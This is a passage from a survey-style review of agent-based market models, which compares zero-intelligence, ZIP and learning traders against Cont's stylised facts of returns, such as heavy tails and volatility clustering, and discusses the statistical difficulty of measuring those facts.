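The asymmetry in timescales came closer to passing. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues compared one-minute volatility with half-hour volatility. Their 103 days of data contain only 1,339 half-hours of trading, so each estimated correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.05, and the difference between two correlations has a margin of about ±0.08. At the first lag, the difference was negative for all thirty shares, as Cont's fact predicts, but it was always within the margin of error.

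The same market-wide shocks hit all thirty shares, and five months contain few such shocks. Thirty negative signs out of thirty are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the shares were independent, in which case they would occur by chance about once in a billion times. The agreement is still suggestive, and Ratliff-Crain and colleagues accept that the asymmetry may hold for shares on average.

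Both of the pooled studies found an asymmetry between past and future. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud saw it clearly in daily data, though it was much smaller than in their model, where past returns fully determine volatility. They checked whether the leverage effect could have produced it, since that effect also distinguishes past from future. The leverage effect's contribution had the opposite sign and was about a tenth of the size.

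The intraday data needed more preparation. Blanc and colleagues divided each return by a forecast of the share's volatility for that day, and then by the volatility of the other shares in the same five minutes. They also dropped about 7% of trading days because of extreme returns. An asymmetry remained, but it grew with the lag, which they believe is partly spurious because even the cleaned returns were not fully stable over time. Single real shares also fail this test on raw prices, so a simulated series that fails it may still be realistic.

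### Shares fall together and rise separately

Gain/loss asymmetry is hard to test partly because Cont's wording allows several tests. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues measured skewness, then checked whether the most extreme returns were mostly losses. On each test, some shares fit the pattern and others did not. Leaving out overnight returns may have hidden some large losses, since Chicheportiche and Bouchaud report that rare news events make overnight returns especially heavy-tailed.

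A larger problem is that the asymmetry may exist in markets but not in single shares. *Inverse Statistics in Economics* compared the waiting times for gains and losses of equal size, and reported an asymmetry that was strongest over short horizons. In *Inverse Statistics for Stocks and Markets*, Johansen, Simonsen and Jensen found it in the Dow, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, but not in the individual shares they examined, which were two thirds of those in the Dow. *Optimal Investment Horizons for Stocks and Markets* reports that it is also missing from the shares' average. This presumably means the average of their separate results, since the Dow is itself an average of prices.

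Johansen and colleagues suggest that the shares move together. For example, suppose that in every 31 trading days, each of thirty shares falls 3% once and rises 3% once. They all fall on the same day but rise on different days, one share a day. No single share has any asymmetry between gains and losses, but an index that weights them equally loses 3% in one day and takes thirty days to regain it, at 0.1% a day.

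Real shares behave somewhat like this. *Time-scale effects on the gain-loss asymmetry in stock indices* (2016) cites evidence that shares are more strongly correlated when the market falls. It describes gain-loss asymmetry as universal among established indices and smaller, but still present, in single shares. *Fear and its implications for stock markets* reports that the relative asymmetry in the Dow is almost constant over a wide range of return levels.

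Poland is an exception to the claim about indices. Załuska-Kotur's *Comparison of gain-loss asymmetry behavior for stocks and indexes* found a strong asymmetry in the broad WIG index. In the WIG20, an index of twenty large companies, the gain and loss curves looked similar, as they did for most individual companies. The slight asymmetry that did appear had the opposite sign.

If synchronised falls cause the asymmetry, a simulator with only one share cannot produce it in the same way, however its traders behave. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues suggest reserving all three missing facts for models with several assets and infrequently sampled prices.

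### Futures, currencies and cryptocurrencies

Safari and colleagues ran a broader test and found more support for the stylised facts. They used minute data on eight futures contracts from 2012 to 2022, monthly data on commodities, bonds and currencies going back as far as 1871, and minute data on Bitcoin and Ethereum. They also used daily series, which they describe both as covering about ten years and as running from February 2022 to the end of 2023. They count seven facts as supported and call the evidence mixed for two others, the absence of autocorrelation and the leverage effect.

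Unlike the Dow study, the futures study reports gain/loss asymmetry and an asymmetry in timescales. The difference may come from the tests or from the assets, which include futures on the FTSE, Nikkei and S&P indices. The futures study tested for gain/loss asymmetry by comparing the tail exponents of losses and gains, and found that losses had the heavier tail across markets and timescales.

That result is puzzling for currencies, because a heavier left tail cannot be a general property of exchange rates. Every fall of the yen against the dollar is a rise of the dollar against the yen, so quoting the rate the other way round swaps the two tails. A consistently heavier left tail in exchange rates against the dollar could reflect something about the dollar in those years, or chance.

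Safari and colleagues found negative correlations for the leverage effect in many assets, but the confidence intervals were too wide to draw firm conclusions about individual assets. Volume and volatility were positively correlated in every minute-level series, but the correlation varied widely, at 0.47 for crude oil, 0.09 for Bitcoin and 0.06 for Nikkei futures.

The easiest fact to find in traditional markets is that the autocorrelation of returns quickly becomes indistinguishable from zero. Cryptocurrencies broke this rule, as the autocorrelation of their one-minute returns faded more slowly. However, *Stylized Facts of High-Frequency Bitcoin Time Series* (2024) cites substantial evidence that cryptocurrencies share the main regularities of foreign exchange markets. *Stylized facts in Web3* (2024), which covers a wider range of tokens and compares Ethereum on centralised and decentralised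 exchanges, again found power-law tails.

### Even the easy facts are hard to measure exactly

Heavy tails are perhaps the easiest fact to detect, but kurtosis measures their heaviness poorly because it does not converge as the sample grows if the tail index is 4 or less. With an index of 3, the largest of n returns grows roughly as n^(1/3), so its fourth power grows as n^(4/3). Kurtosis uses the average fourth power, so dividing by n leaves growth of n^(1/3), and eight times as much data typically doubles the kurtosis.

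Each Dow share had about 40,000 one-minute returns, and a single return of 80 standard deviations would give a sample of that size a kurtosis of 1,000. The range in kurtosis across shares, from 10 to over 1,000, may mostly reflect which shares happened to have an extreme one-minute return.

If the tail index were slightly above 4, the kurtosis would be finite but still hard to estimate, because its sampling error depends on the eighth moment, which is infinite unless the index exceeds 8. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, who put the index near 4, found that estimates based on fourth moments remained "quite unstable" even after they pooled the shares and truncated the largest returns.

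The tail index is a better target, but estimating it takes a lot of data. For independent returns, the Hill estimate has a standard error of about α/√k, where α is the tail index and k is the number of returns in the tail. With an index of 3 and 100 tail points, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6. Narrowing that to ±0.1 would take about 3,500 tail points, or 350,000 returns if the tail is the largest 1%.

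Real extreme returns cluster, which makes the error in the estimated tail index larger still. The Fano factors for one-minute returns in the Dow shares are around 3, so 100 extreme returns carry roughly as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.3 to about 0.5. A simulated market with an estimated index of 2.5 and a real share with an estimated index of 3.5 might therefore have the same true index.

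Published values may also follow different conventions. Blanc and colleagues report a Hill exponent of 4.5 for American shares, but their formula adds 1 to the usual estimate to give the exponent of the density, so the corresponding tail index is 3.5.

The exponent β for the slow decay of volatility depends on the curve fitted to the data. Safari and colleagues fitted a pure power law and got 0.33 for minute data, 0.45 (standard error 0.07) for daily data and 0.38 for monthly data. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud added an exponential cut-off at 290 days to their curve for daily share data and got 0.14. That is below Cont's range of 0.2 to 0.4, but few people would conclude that volatility in American shares does not decay slowly.

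Correcting returns for volatility can remove heavy tails by construction. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues divided each return by the standard deviation of that day's returns, including the return itself. A day has only about 19 twenty-minute returns, so a corrected return can't exceed about 4.5 standard deviations, however large the original was. This cap probably explains part of why their corrected kurtosis reaches the noise level at twenty minutes. Blanc and colleagues avoided the problem by basing the correction only on earlier days and other shares. Safari and colleagues corrected with a GARCH model, and the tails stayed heavy.

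Aggregational Gaussianity is similarly easy to misjudge, because the Anderson–Darling statistic grows with sample size as well as with distance from a normal distribution. Safari and colleagues report that for the cryptocurrencies it fell from 16,580 for two-minute returns to 17 for 1,024-minute returns. The longer interval leaves 512 times fewer returns, which alone would reduce the statistic to about 32, so most of the apparent approach to normality could come from the smaller sample. For the futures, the statistic fell from 4,065 at two minutes to 0.24 at 512 minutes. The smaller sample alone would have reduced it only to about 16, so those returns did come closer to a normal distribution.

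## How many of the facts appear when traders act at random?

The case for random traders began with Gode and Sunder (1993), who ran the same double auction with graduate business students and with zero-intelligence (ZI) programs. They did not test price statistics but compared allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total profit as a share of the maximum possible. Markets of constrained ZI traders, which could not quote a loss-making price, reached about 99%, much the same as the students. Without the constraint, efficiency was around 90% or lower, as Ladley reports. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever its traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

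Efficiency depends on who trades with whom, not on the prices they trade at. Suppose a buyer values a unit at $12 and a seller can supply it for $8. Their trade creates $4 of profit at any price in between. If successive trades like this swung between $8.50 and $11.50, the market would be as efficient as one where every trade happened at $10, even though each return would be about 30% in size. We therefore can't infer from an efficiency of 99% whether returns show heavy tails or volatility clustering. Financial researchers took from the experiment its method of using random traders as a baseline.

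### Orders that arrive at fixed rates

The best-tested random model of an order book has no individual traders, only streams of orders. Daniels and co-authors built it, and Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, compared it with real data. It works as follows:

1. Limit orders arrive at a constant rate of α shares per unit of price and time. A buy order is equally likely to land at any price below the best ask, and a sell order at any price above the best bid.
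2. Market orders arrive at a constant rate of μ shares per unit of time and trade at the best available price.
3. Each waiting order has the same chance, δ per unit of time, of being cancelled.

All orders have the same size, σ, and buying is as likely as selling. None of the rates depends on what prices have done.

Prices move because the book has gaps. When a market order or a cancellation removes the last order at the best ask, that price jumps across the gap, and a new sell order inside the spread brings it back down. Each change in the best ask also changes where the next buy orders can land, so the orders affect prices and prices affect where later orders go. This feedback makes the model hard to solve exactly, but approximations and simulations give two simple laws. The average spread should be

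s = (μ/α) f(ε), with ε = σδ/μ and f(ε) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4)

and the price diffusion rate, which is the variance of price changes per unit of time, should be

D = k μ^(5/2) δ^(1/2) σ^(−1/2) α^(−2)

where k is a constant. If limit orders arrive twice as fast and nothing else changes, the spread halves and the diffusion rate falls to a quarter. If market orders arrive twice as fast, the diffusion rate rises almost sixfold. Impatient traders make a market volatile, and the formula gives the amount.

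Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on eleven shares from the London Stock Exchange, using about six million orders and cancellations from August 1998 to April 2000. For each share they measured the order rates and the average order size, put them into the formulas and compared the results with its actual spread and diffusion rate over the same period. The model explained 96% of the variation in spreads across the shares and 76% of the variation in diffusion rates. On logarithmic scales, where a perfect prediction would give a slope of 1, the slope was 0.99 ± 0.10 for the spread and 1.33 ± 0.25 for the diffusion rate.

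These are impressive numbers for a model without any strategy, but they come from only eleven data points. The model also predicts differences between shares better than it predicts the level for any one share. Real limit orders cluster near the best prices instead of spreading evenly, so the researchers had to choose a price window for measuring α and δ, and that choice affects the scale of the predictions. *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) later tested several ZI models on 54 pairs of stocks and markets. The models had substantial predictive power, especially for liquid stocks, and the more complicated versions did no better than one with constant rates.

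However, Cont's eleven facts don't include the spread or the level of volatility. One share can be ten times as volatile as another and still have the same tail index and volatility clustering. This model reproduces Cont's facts poorly. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that its price changes reverse too often, and Mike and Farmer describe its returns as thin-tailed in *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility*.

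### A market whose memory is in its order book

Maslov, in *Simple model of a limit order-driven market*, changed where traders place their orders and got very different prices. At each step one new trader arrives, equally likely to be a buyer or a seller. Half the time the trader sends a market order. Otherwise the trader places a limit order at a small random distance from the last trade price, above it to sell and below it to buy. Every order is for one unit, and in the basic version nobody cancels orders.

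This market has heavy tails, with a tail index of about 2, at the edge of Cont's range. It also has volatility clustering. The autocorrelation of absolute price changes falls as a power law with exponent β of 0.5, not far above the 0.2 to 0.4 in Cont's list. The traders have no memory, but the order book retains the effects of earlier trading. While the price stays in one region, new limit orders pile up there and hold it in place. When it reaches a region with few orders, it moves in large jumps. Since orders wait until the price comes back to them, a calm or turbulent period can affect the book for a very long time.

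The same pile of orders causes the model's worst failure, which is that prices move too little over long periods. The typical price move over a time t grows as t^H, where H is called the Hurst exponent. A random walk has H = 0.5, so prices move four times as far in sixteen times as long. Maslov found H = 0.25 in the model, so prices move only twice as far in that time. The waiting orders keep pushing the price back to where it has been. In a real market, traders would soon exploit that pattern and remove it.

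Allowing cancellations largely solves this problem. In a model by Challet and Stinchcombe, described in *Limit Order Books* (2010), orders can disappear from the book at random, and H rises to about 0.5 over long periods. Slanina (2008), in *Critical comparison of several order-book models for stock-market fluctuations*, added cancellations to Maslov's model and found the same improvement. With rare cancellations, the tail index rose from 2 to 3 or more, closer to real shares, but with more frequent ones, very large returns disappeared and the power law broke down. Volatility also lost some of its memory, with β rising from 0.5 to about 0.62, because cancellations remove the old orders that carry it.

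### Heavy tails from a budget and an opinion

Order-stream models do not represent the traders who send the orders. *Fundamentalists clashing over the book* (LiCalzi and Pellizzari, 2003) adds traders with minimal behaviour. Its market has 3,410 potential traders, about half of them active at any time. Each has limited cash and shares, cannot borrow or sell short, and has a private estimate of what the share is worth. In the zero-intelligence (ZI) version, a trader bids a random price up to 5% below that estimate and asks a random price up to 5% above it. In the other version, all traders are fundamentalists who also take account of interest rates, risk and how long they plan to invest.

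Daily returns had heavy tails in both versions, with an excess kurtosis of 8.44 for the ZI traders and 43.92 for the fundamentalists. LiCalzi and Pellizzari varied the parameters and the distributions, and the heavy tails remained unless trading almost stopped. They conclude that the tails come from the structure of the market rather than the details of traders' behaviour.

The difference between the two kurtosis figures may mean little, because a single return of 17 standard deviations in the benchmark simulation's 2,000 or so trading days could produce a kurtosis of 44. The paper does mention an outlier in an otherwise calm year of prices. The finding that returns have heavier tails than a normal distribution is much better supported, since tests rejected normality in every simulation.

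LiCalzi and Pellizzari also write that market structure alone cannot explain volatility clustering, which seems to contradict Maslov. The results probably differ because their exchange empties the book at the end of each day, whereas Maslov's clustering depends on orders that stay in the book for a long time. Their result applies only to their own market structure, and a different one can produce clustering.

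### Order flow copied from real traders

Mike and Farmer kept the random orders but drew them from distributions fitted to real ones. They started with 2.3 million orders for AstraZeneca shares, placed in London between May 2000 and December 2002, and found three regularities:

- **Direction.** Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and sell orders follow sell orders. The pattern is still detectable 10,000 trades later. Mike and Farmer attribute it to traders who split a large order into many small ones.
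- **Price.** Most orders land near the best price, but some land extremely far away. A very heavy-tailed distribution fits the distances fairly well.
- **Cancellation.** The chance that a trader cancels an order depends on how far the market has moved from it, on the balance of buy and sell orders, and on the total number of orders in the book.

They then fitted the same model to the order flow of other shares, 25 samples in all, and simulated prices without adjusting anything to the real prices. In ten samples, all with low volatility and a small tick size, the simulated returns and spreads closely matched the real ones. For AstraZeneca, the real average absolute return was 0.054% and the simulated one 0.052%, with tail indices of 2.4 and 2.2 respectively. In nine samples with higher volatility, the simulated volatility was too low, in one case about a third of the real figure. In the remaining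 six, which had large tick sizes, orders accumulated in the book without limit and the simulated price stopped moving.

The ten successes are the closest quantitative match to real returns that any of these models achieves. But much of the realism comes from the data used as inputs. Mike and Farmer say that a model with two power laws among its inputs can be expected to produce a power law in its output. When they decided the direction of each order by a coin toss, the tails became much thinner and no longer matched the real ones. Depending on how widely orders were spread in price, the tail index ranged from about 3 to 4.5, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 when the order flow had strong memory.

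Even with that memory, volatility clustering was too weak. The Hurst exponent of AstraZeneca's volatility was 0.78 in the real data and 0.64 in the model, which correspond to β of 0.44 and 0.72. The autocorrelation of returns also took longer to fade than in the real data, because the simulated traders don't adjust to expected orders. In a real market, traders offer more shares for sale when they expect more buying, which stops persistent buying from pushing prices steadily up.

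### Why the sources disagree about ZI markets

Some papers report that zero-intelligence markets have heavy tails and long memory, and others that they don't. Most of the disagreement arises because the papers use the term for different models. According to *Econophysics* (2009), Stigler simulated purely random orders in 1964, long before Gode and Sunder introduced the term "zero-intelligence". *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) applies the term loosely to any model whose agents have minimal cognitive capacity, and calls the versions with more realistic order flow "low intelligence" models. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) describes "near zero intelligence" traders, who take account of recent average prices.

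Slanina's comparison is especially useful here because he simulated several models himself and measured them all in the same way.

| Model | Where orders go | Tails of returns | Memory in volatility | Price over long periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak, Paczuski and Shubik | Waiting orders wander up and down in price | Thin | Not measured | Stays near the middle of a fixed range |
| Stigler | Anywhere in a fixed price range | No realistic tail; the range cuts returns off | Short: β about 1.3 | Confined to the range |
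| Uniform placement, a variant of the model by Daniels and co-authors | Anywhere in a fixed range, with many cancellations | No realistic tail; the range cuts returns off | Fades faster than a power law | Confined to the range |
| Maslov | Next to the last price | Heavy: tail index 2 | Long: β about 0.5 | Moves too slowly: H = 0.25 |
| Maslov with cancellations | Next to the last price | Heavy if cancellations are rare | Long: β about 0.62 | Random walk |
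| Genoa market, simplified | Further from the price after volatile periods | Heavy: tail index adjustable | Slow exponential decay | Random walk |

A ZI market can therefore have heavy or thin tails, depending on a seemingly minor rule about where traders place orders. The simplified Genoa model has the most flexible tails, but its traders respond to past volatility, so they don't act entirely at random. The strength of that response determines the tail index, and Slanina sees no independent reason to prefer one strength to another.

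He concludes that none of the models is satisfactory, partly because none reaches the Hurst exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 that he and Maslov take as the real value. That target is hard to reconcile with Cont's first fact, since uncorrelated returns give an exponent of 0.5. By Cont's standard, the models whose prices end up as random walks pass this test.

### The score, fact by fact

| Fact | In ZI markets |
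|---|---|
| 1. Absence of autocorrelation | Partly: returns reverse too much at first; cancellations restore a random walk over longer periods |
| 2. Heavy tails | Yes in some models, no in others |
| 3. Gain/loss asymmetry | No, if buying and selling follow the same rules |
| 4. Aggregational Gaussianity | No in Maslov's basic model; unclear with cancellations |
| 5. Intermittency | Probably, where volatility clusters |
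| 6. Volatility clustering | Yes where old orders stay in the book; otherwise weak or absent |
| 7. Conditional heavy tails | Not tested |
| 8. Slow decay of autocorrelation in absolute returns | Partly: a power law in some models, but too steep |
| 9. Leverage effect | No, if buying and selling follow the same rules |
| 10. Volume/volatility correlation | Not tested; impossible per trade if all orders have the same size |
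| 11. Asymmetry in timescales | Not tested |

The reversals behind the first entry have two causes. One is the bid-ask bounce, which real trade prices show too. The other is that the best bid and best ask tend to reverse in the model that Farmer and colleagues tested, so reversals remain even in the mid-price. Waiting orders become denser away from the middle of the book, so a price that has just risen meets more resistance if it keeps rising than if it falls back. Farmer and colleagues point out that if real returns are uncorrelated, real order flow must have some positive autocorrelation to offset this effect. Mike and Farmer's data also show this autocorrelation.

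The two asymmetries between rises and falls are missing because buying and selling follow identical rules in the models by Maslov and by Daniels and co-authors. Swapping every buy order for a sell order, and vice versa, gives a mirror image of the price history that was just as likely to occur. Skewness and the leverage correlation both change sign in the mirror image, so their true values must be zero. Giving buyers and sellers different rules could produce the asymmetries, but the modeller would then have put them in by hand.

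Maslov's basic model does not reproduce aggregational Gaussianity. Slanina compared its returns over intervals from one step to 100,000 steps and found that, after rescaling, their distributions lay on a single heavy-tailed curve. When the model includes cancellations, the shape does change with the interval, but he did not test whether it approaches a normal distribution over longer intervals.

Of the models Slanina compares, Maslov's model with a few cancellations comes closest to matching Cont's list. It produces heavy tails and volatility clustering, probably intermittency, and parts of facts 1 and 8. A simple alternation of calm and turbulent periods can produce most of these, and in this model the uneven order book causes that alternation.

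### Is zero enough?

The claim that market rules alone generate the stylised facts became known as the "zero is enough" hypothesis. Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012), in *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis*, accept that ZI traders can produce the facts qualitatively, but argue that the resemblance is superficial. They found that it usually hides unrealistic price movements within the day and returns of the wrong size. The prices become more realistic only as the modeller restricts the traders' choices, until it is "hard to claim that their behaviour is completely random". Even heavily restricted traders could not reproduce real price series, and basic statistics of the simulated returns rarely equalled the real ones. They conclude that stylised facts from ZI traders are useless for financial engineering.

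The other studies support their point about restrictions. LiCalzi and Pellizzari give their ZI traders budgets and opinions about value, and insist that these are not "noise traders". Mike and Farmer's best results depend on order flow that reflects the habits of real traders, and those habits still need to be explained.

The claim that zero-intelligence models have no quantitative predictive power is too broad. Farmer and colleagues used one to predict differences in spreads between London shares very well. Brandouy and colleagues are concerned with returns, and they apply a stricter standard than Cont's list does. The claim is stronger for returns, although Mike and Farmer's ten good matches count against it if their model qualifies as zero-intelligence.

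A pure ZI market is unlikely to produce the right amount of volatility and the right tails, which a bank needs to price options. But Maslov's market is enough to show that volatility clustering does not require strategy. So heavy tails or volatility clustering in a market of reinforcement-learning traders are evidence that learning produced them only if random traders on the same exchange do not produce them too.

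## Does a little strategy, as in ZIP traders, improve the match?

Random traders on a suitable exchange already produce heavy tails and some volatility clustering. Cliff's ZIP trader is the best-known trader that adds a little strategy, but direct tests of it against Cont's stylised facts are very hard to find, and the closest experiment found no improvement.

### How a ZIP trader sets its price

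Let λ be a ZIP trader's limit price, which the experimenter sets, and μ the trader's profit margin. A seller quotes p = λ(1 + μ) and a buyer quotes p = λ(1 − μ).

After every quote in the market, the trader raises its margin, lowers it or leaves it alone. The decision depends on the trader's own price, whether it still has something to trade, whether the last quote was a bid or an ask, and whether anybody accepted that quote. Cliff (2007), in *My Family and Other Algorithms*, writes that he found the rules by asking himself what he would do as the trader, and then refined them by trial and error. For sellers, with q as the price of the last quote, the rules are:

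| Last quote | Sellers that raise their margin | Sellers that lower their margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bid, accepted | All that quote q or less | Those with goods left that quote q or more |
| Ask, accepted | All that quote q or less | None |
| Ask, ignored | None | Those with goods left that quote q or more |
| Bid, ignored | None | None |

A seller asking less than the latest trade price could have charged more, so it raises its margin. A seller asking more than a successful bid has lost a sale to a cheaper rival, so it lowers its margin. Buyers adjust their margins by the same logic.

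The size of the change comes from the Widrow–Hoff rule, a simple learning rule that moves a number part of the way towards a target. The target τ is the last quote q plus a small random disturbance. For a seller, the calculation is:

Δ = β(τ − p)

Γ = γ × (previous Γ) + (1 − γ) × Δ

new μ = (p + Γ)/λ − 1

The learning rate β sets how much of the gap the trader closes at each step. The momentum γ, between 0 and 1, carries over part of the previous change, so one odd quote has less effect.

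Suppose a seller has a limit of 100 and a margin of 20%, so it quotes 120. Another seller accepts a bid at 110. With a learning rate of 0.3, no momentum and no random disturbance, Δ is 0.3 × (110 − 120), or −3. The first seller's quote falls to 117 and its margin to 17%. If another bid at 110 is accepted, the quote falls to 114.9. With a momentum of 0.5 and no earlier change to carry over, the first step would have been half as large, taking the quote to 118.5.

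Each ZIP trader has its own learning rate, momentum and starting margin, drawn at random from ranges the experimenter chooses. The traders in a market therefore differ slightly, even though they all follow the same rules.

### A trader built for calm prices

Gode and Sunder's results suggested that traders need no intelligence to reach the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. Cliff designed ZIP to show how much intelligence they need. Cliff (2008) recounts in lecture slides that he analysed the probability distributions of the ZI traders' quotes, predicted when constrained ZI traders would miss the equilibrium, and confirmed these failures in simulation.

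For example, suppose twenty sellers can each supply one unit for $50 and ten buyers will each pay up to $100. Half the sellers will fail to sell, so competition should push the price down to $50. But constrained ZI traders trade at random prices between $50 and $100, and the average stays well above $50 however long the market runs. ZIP sellers that fail to sell keep cutting their margins, which pulls the price down. *Zero is Not Enough* reports that in experiments like those of Gode and Sunder, groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to the human data than ZI traders did.

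Cliff's test of ZIP traders is very different from Cont's. When Cliff later used a genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on natural selection) to tune the traders' parameters, he scored each market by the root mean square distance of its trade prices from equilibrium, with lower scores better. In a market with a score of zero and a constant equilibrium, every trade would happen at the same price, so all returns would be zero and there would be no tails or volatility to measure. Cont's facts describe prices that keep moving, often sharply, so a trader that does very well on Cliff's test could do badly on Cont's.

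A ZIP market can still have volatile periods if supply or demand changes. Cliff's experiments include sudden shifts of this kind, after which the traders have to find a new equilibrium. Volatility should be high just after a shift and then fade, which is a form of volatility clustering, but the experimenter determines its timing.

The turbulence would probably also fade too fast. With a learning rate of 0.3, a seller whose quote is 10 above a fixed target is 7 above it after one adjustment and less than 0.3 above it after ten. This decay is exponential, whereas the decay in Cont's eighth fact is much slower. A population with many different learning rates could produce a sum of exponentials that looks like a power law for a while, so a ZIP market might match that fact better than a single ZIP trader does.

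The original ZIP design left out two features of real markets, an order book and traders who act on price forecasts. Its traders responded only to the latest quote, so old orders could not make volatility cluster as they do in Maslov's model. Other researchers later adapted ZIP to order books with minor changes. Cliff describes ZIP as an algorithm for executing trades that "doesn't do prediction or make investment decisions", so ZIP traders cannot buy because a price is rising, as chartists do.

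Most studies of ZIP measure how well the traders do, not how realistic the prices are. The IBM experiments measured efficiency, defined as a trader's actual profit divided by the profit it would have made at the equilibrium price. ZIP traders averaged 1.03 over two experiments, and humans averaged 0.88 over six. Cliff ran more than 3.4 million market sessions for *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* and found that simpler strategies could routinely beat one that many had considered the best. These results help in choosing a trading algorithm, but they don't show whether returns have heavy tails.

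### Adding strategy in steps

Palit, Phelps and Ng (2012) ran the experiment closest to this question in *Can a zero-intelligence plus model explain the stylized facts*. They reasoned that because ZI models explain some stylised facts and models with strategic traders explain others, a hybrid with minimal strategy might explain all of them. They expected the match with real data to improve as they gradually made the traders more strategic.

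Researchers ran several versions of a zero-intelligence (ZI) market, each adding a small amount of strategic behaviour, and tested the returns for fat tails, volatility clustering, persistence (whether past movements have a lasting influence) and non-Gaussianity (whether the distribution differs from a normal one). To their surprise, the added strategy did not make the returns more realistic. They took this as support for the view that some market phenomena come from more sophisticated learning, interaction and adaptation.

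Palit and colleagues use "zero-intelligence plus" to mean ZI models with some strategy added, which need not be Cliff's ZIP algorithm, so their result does not show that ZIP traders fail. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* describes Cliff's own trader as maintaining a belief about value based on recent orders, but in Cliff's account the trader is given its limit price and adapts only its margin.

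The four properties also cover only part of Cont's list. Two of them overlap, since any distribution with fat tails is non-Gaussian, and none concerns trading volume or the differences between rises and falls. Some ZI markets already have fat tails, which leaves little room for improvement on that property. The result is therefore evidence against the general claim that more strategy makes a market more realistic. It is weaker evidence that only sophisticated learning can help, because other small additions might still work.

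In a preliminary paper, Hawley, LeBaron and colleagues (2024) report that a very simple change to traders' behaviour made simulated volatility persistent. They began with Chiarella and Iori's well-known order-book model, in which traders have almost no intelligence. That model reproduced several features of real order books but not the long persistence of volatility. The effect of the change depends critically on how the supply of waiting orders and the demand for them vary over time. The kind of strategy, and how it interacts with the book, may therefore matter more than the amount of strategy.

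A later study, *Learning is Neither Sufficient Nor Necessary* (Rayner, Phelps and Constantinou, 2013), casts doubt on the need for learning. It simulated 1,000 traders who forecast returns from a fundamental value, past prices and random noise. In an existing version of the model, each trader has its own weights for these three inputs. Every 5,000 steps, the traders imitate those with more accurate forecasts, and a few change a weight at random.

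While the traders were learning, 74% of 500 runs showed long memory in volatility. When the researchers stopped the learning and let each trader keep the strategy it had reached, the share fell to 3%, so a good mix of strategies was not enough by itself to produce long memory.

They also built a version in which each trader uses only one kind of forecast and some traders bet against the learned trend. This time they removed the imitation but still let traders change strategy at random.

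| Market | Series with long memory in volatility |
|---|---|
| Original model, traders learning | 74% of runs |
| Original model, learning stopped | 3% of runs |
| New model, traders learning | 84% of runs |
| New model, random changes only | 83% of runs |
| Nine London shares, April to June 2008 | 90% of trading days |

In the new model, learning made almost no difference. Rayner and colleagues conclude that long memory comes from traders continually switching strategies, whatever makes them switch. Simple traders may therefore need to change their behaviour over time, but not necessarily in an intelligent way.

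The new model matches other stylised facts less well. Its returns had an excess kurtosis of 1.5, with or without learning, compared with 13.9 for the real shares. Long memory in volatility can evidently appear even when the tails of returns are far too thin. The model's prices also reversed too often. The Hurst exponent of returns, which is 0.5 for a random walk, was 0.31 in the model and 0.46 in the real data.

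### How much more a learner can earn

*Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wright and Wellman, 2018) compared ZI traders with a reinforcement learner on profit rather than realism. The market had one market maker and sixteen other traders, all of whom could estimate what the share would be worth at the end of the session. Each ZI trader set its target profit at random from a fixed range. In most versions, it would also trade at once if the current quote offered at least half of that target.

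The researchers first tuned the ZI traders, because a learner can easily beat badly chosen random traders. They looked for a Nash equilibrium among ten ZI strategies, a combination in which no trader can expect to gain by switching to another strategy. They then replaced one ZI trader with a Q-learner and trained it over a million simulated sessions.

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it updates the entry:

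Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ρ [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, ρ is the learning rate and γ is the discount on later rewards, not ZIP's momentum. Like the ZIP rule, this update moves a number part of the way towards a target. But a ZIP trader adjusts one margin, while this learner had a table of 1,620 entries, one for each of ten actions in each of 162 situations. The situations depended on the profit available from trading at once, the trader's private value for the next unit, recent prices, the time since the last trade, and whether it was buying or selling. The ten actions were the same ten ZI strategies, so the learner's advantage came from choosing the right one for each situation.

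In one equilibrium, every ZI trader demanded a profit of between 380 and 420 per unit and earned an average of 461.8 per session. The Q-learner earned 468.1, or 1.4% more. It found a more profitable strategy in all twenty equilibria the researchers tested, but the gain was small compared with the profit lost by choosing a poor ZI strategy. A better learning method might have found more, so the gain is a lower bound on what adaptation could earn.

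Much of the benefit of adapting came from a simple rule that let ZI traders accept a good offer when it appeared, even if it gave them only half their target. Without this rule, the learner's average advantage rose from 4.7 to 10.9, so even a small amount of strategy left the learner much less to gain.

Wright and Wellman conclude that their findings generally support using well-tuned ZI traders in studies of double auctions. This conclusion is reasonable if the concern is that real traders would quickly abandon such a strategy for a more profitable one. But it does not show that the resulting prices are realistic, because we can infer little about the pattern of returns from profit or allocative efficiency.

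Traders can also earn similar profits while placing very different orders. Without the rule for accepting good offers, the ZI traders' average demand at equilibrium fell from about 400 to 200, so their waiting orders lay much closer to the estimated value of the share. In Slanina's comparison of random-order models, the placement of orders can determine whether returns have heavy or thin tails. Wright and Wellman's learner was also only one of sixteen traders, and the others did not adapt to it, so its 1.4% advantage is weak evidence of what prices would look like if all sixteen were learning at once.

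## How did earlier models with adapting traders reproduce the facts?

When every trader in a market adapts, each one changes the conditions the others are adapting to, and this feedback can make prices alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Economists and physicists built simulated markets of this kind well before deep learning. A few also slowed the learning or switched it off to see which stylised facts disappeared.

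### Forecasting rules that evolve

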